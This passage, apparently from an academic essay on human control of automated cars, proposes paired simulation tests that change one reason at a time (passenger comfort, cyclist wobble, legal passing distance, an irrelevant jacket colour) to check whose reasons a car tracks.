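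Some of this evidence can come from other kinds of study. Verhagen and colleagues, whose work inspired the experiment, combined players' reports with behavioural measures in a firefighting game with robots, but they assessed tracing, not tracking. Neither their game nor the simulator measures how a car responds to the reasons of a regulator or other road users. The motorcyclist was simulated, so there was no rider to ask whether the car had left enough room.

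### A test that changes the reasons

As Nozick's conditionals imply, tracking depends on what a system would do if the reasons were different. The Tesla drivers described what had happened on particular trips. The simulator participants all had the same instructions, and the researchers varied the control mode and the motorcycle's position, but not what anyone wanted or what the road rules required. A more direct test would run the same situation twice with one reason changed.

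Suppose testers want to know whose reasons an automated car tracks when it passes a cyclist. They could run pairs of simulations with the same road, traffic and starting speed, changing only one thing in each pair:

| Whose reason | What the testers change | What the car should do if it tracks the reason |
|---|---|---|
| The passenger's | Whether she tells the car that she gets carsick | Brake and steer more gently |
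| The cyclist's | Whether the cyclist is wobbling | Leave more room for a wobbling cyclist |
| The road authority's | Whether the minimum passing distance is 1.5 or 2 metres | Keep the distance currently required |
| Nobody's | Whether the cyclist's jacket is blue or red | Behave the same way |

The testers have to fill in the last column before they run the simulations, because otherwise they could interpret almost any difference as a response to the reason. They also have to repeat each pair many times in random order, because a car or its driver may behave slightly differently even when nothing has changed.

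The jacket is included to test whether the car responds to something irrelevant to the danger, just as a picture of a husky without snow tests whether an image classifier relies on the background. Suppose one car leaves at least half a metre more room for a wobbling cyclist in 90 out of 100 pairs, but does the same for a red jacket in 80 out of 100. The 90 successes are then poor evidence that it tracks the danger to the cyclist. A second car that leaves the extra room for wobbling in 70 pairs and for the jacket in only 5 tracks the danger better, despite having fewer successes.

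The testers' definition of a reason determines what they may change. If a reason is something a person wants, they can change what she wants and leave the road as it was. If it is a fact that counts in favour of an action, such as the cyclist's wobble, they have to change that fact and keep everything else constant, including what everyone wants. A car that leaves more room only when its passenger worries about the cyclist tracks the passenger's concern rather than the danger.

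For a partly automated car, testers should repeat the runs with an attentive driver and a distracted one, and record the automation's steering separately from the car's path. The automation in the Delft simulator would fail the test, because its recorded path would be the same whatever the driver wanted. The car as a whole could still pass with an attentive driver. If it then failed with a distracted one, the testers would know that its tracking depended on the driver's attention.

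Changing what people want is hard in an experiment. Participants who pretend to be in a hurry may not drive like people who are late, though researchers could give them a real reason to hurry by paying a bonus for arriving early. The choice of what to change also affects what the test shows. If a passenger tells the car she feels carsick, the test shows whether the car responds to her words. To test whether it responds to her discomfort, researchers would have to compare silent passengers who feel sick with silent passengers who feel well.

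A regulator's reasons can also change outside the laboratory. If one region raises the minimum passing distance and its neighbour does not, researchers could compare cars on similar roads in both regions before and after the change. This would show whether the cars adapt and how long the manufacturer takes to update the software. The comparison would be unreliable if the first region rebuilt its cycle lanes at the same time, since the cars might be responding to the new lanes.

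The maker's reasons are harder for outsiders to vary, because only the maker can change its design goals and rewrite the software to match. A regulator could ask for two versions, one designed to put more weight on comfort and the other on saving time, and compare them on the same roads. This would show whether the software carries out the maker's stated goals, but not whether those are the maker's real goals.

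Somebody still has to choose the reasons to test and the correct response to each. If a car leaves two metres when the law requires two, it responds to the rule, but this does not show that two metres is enough. A car could also pass every test and still ignore a reason nobody thought to include, such as the spray from a puddle. Testers could reduce this risk by asking cyclists to propose some of the pairs and by withholding the pairs from the manufacturer until the test.
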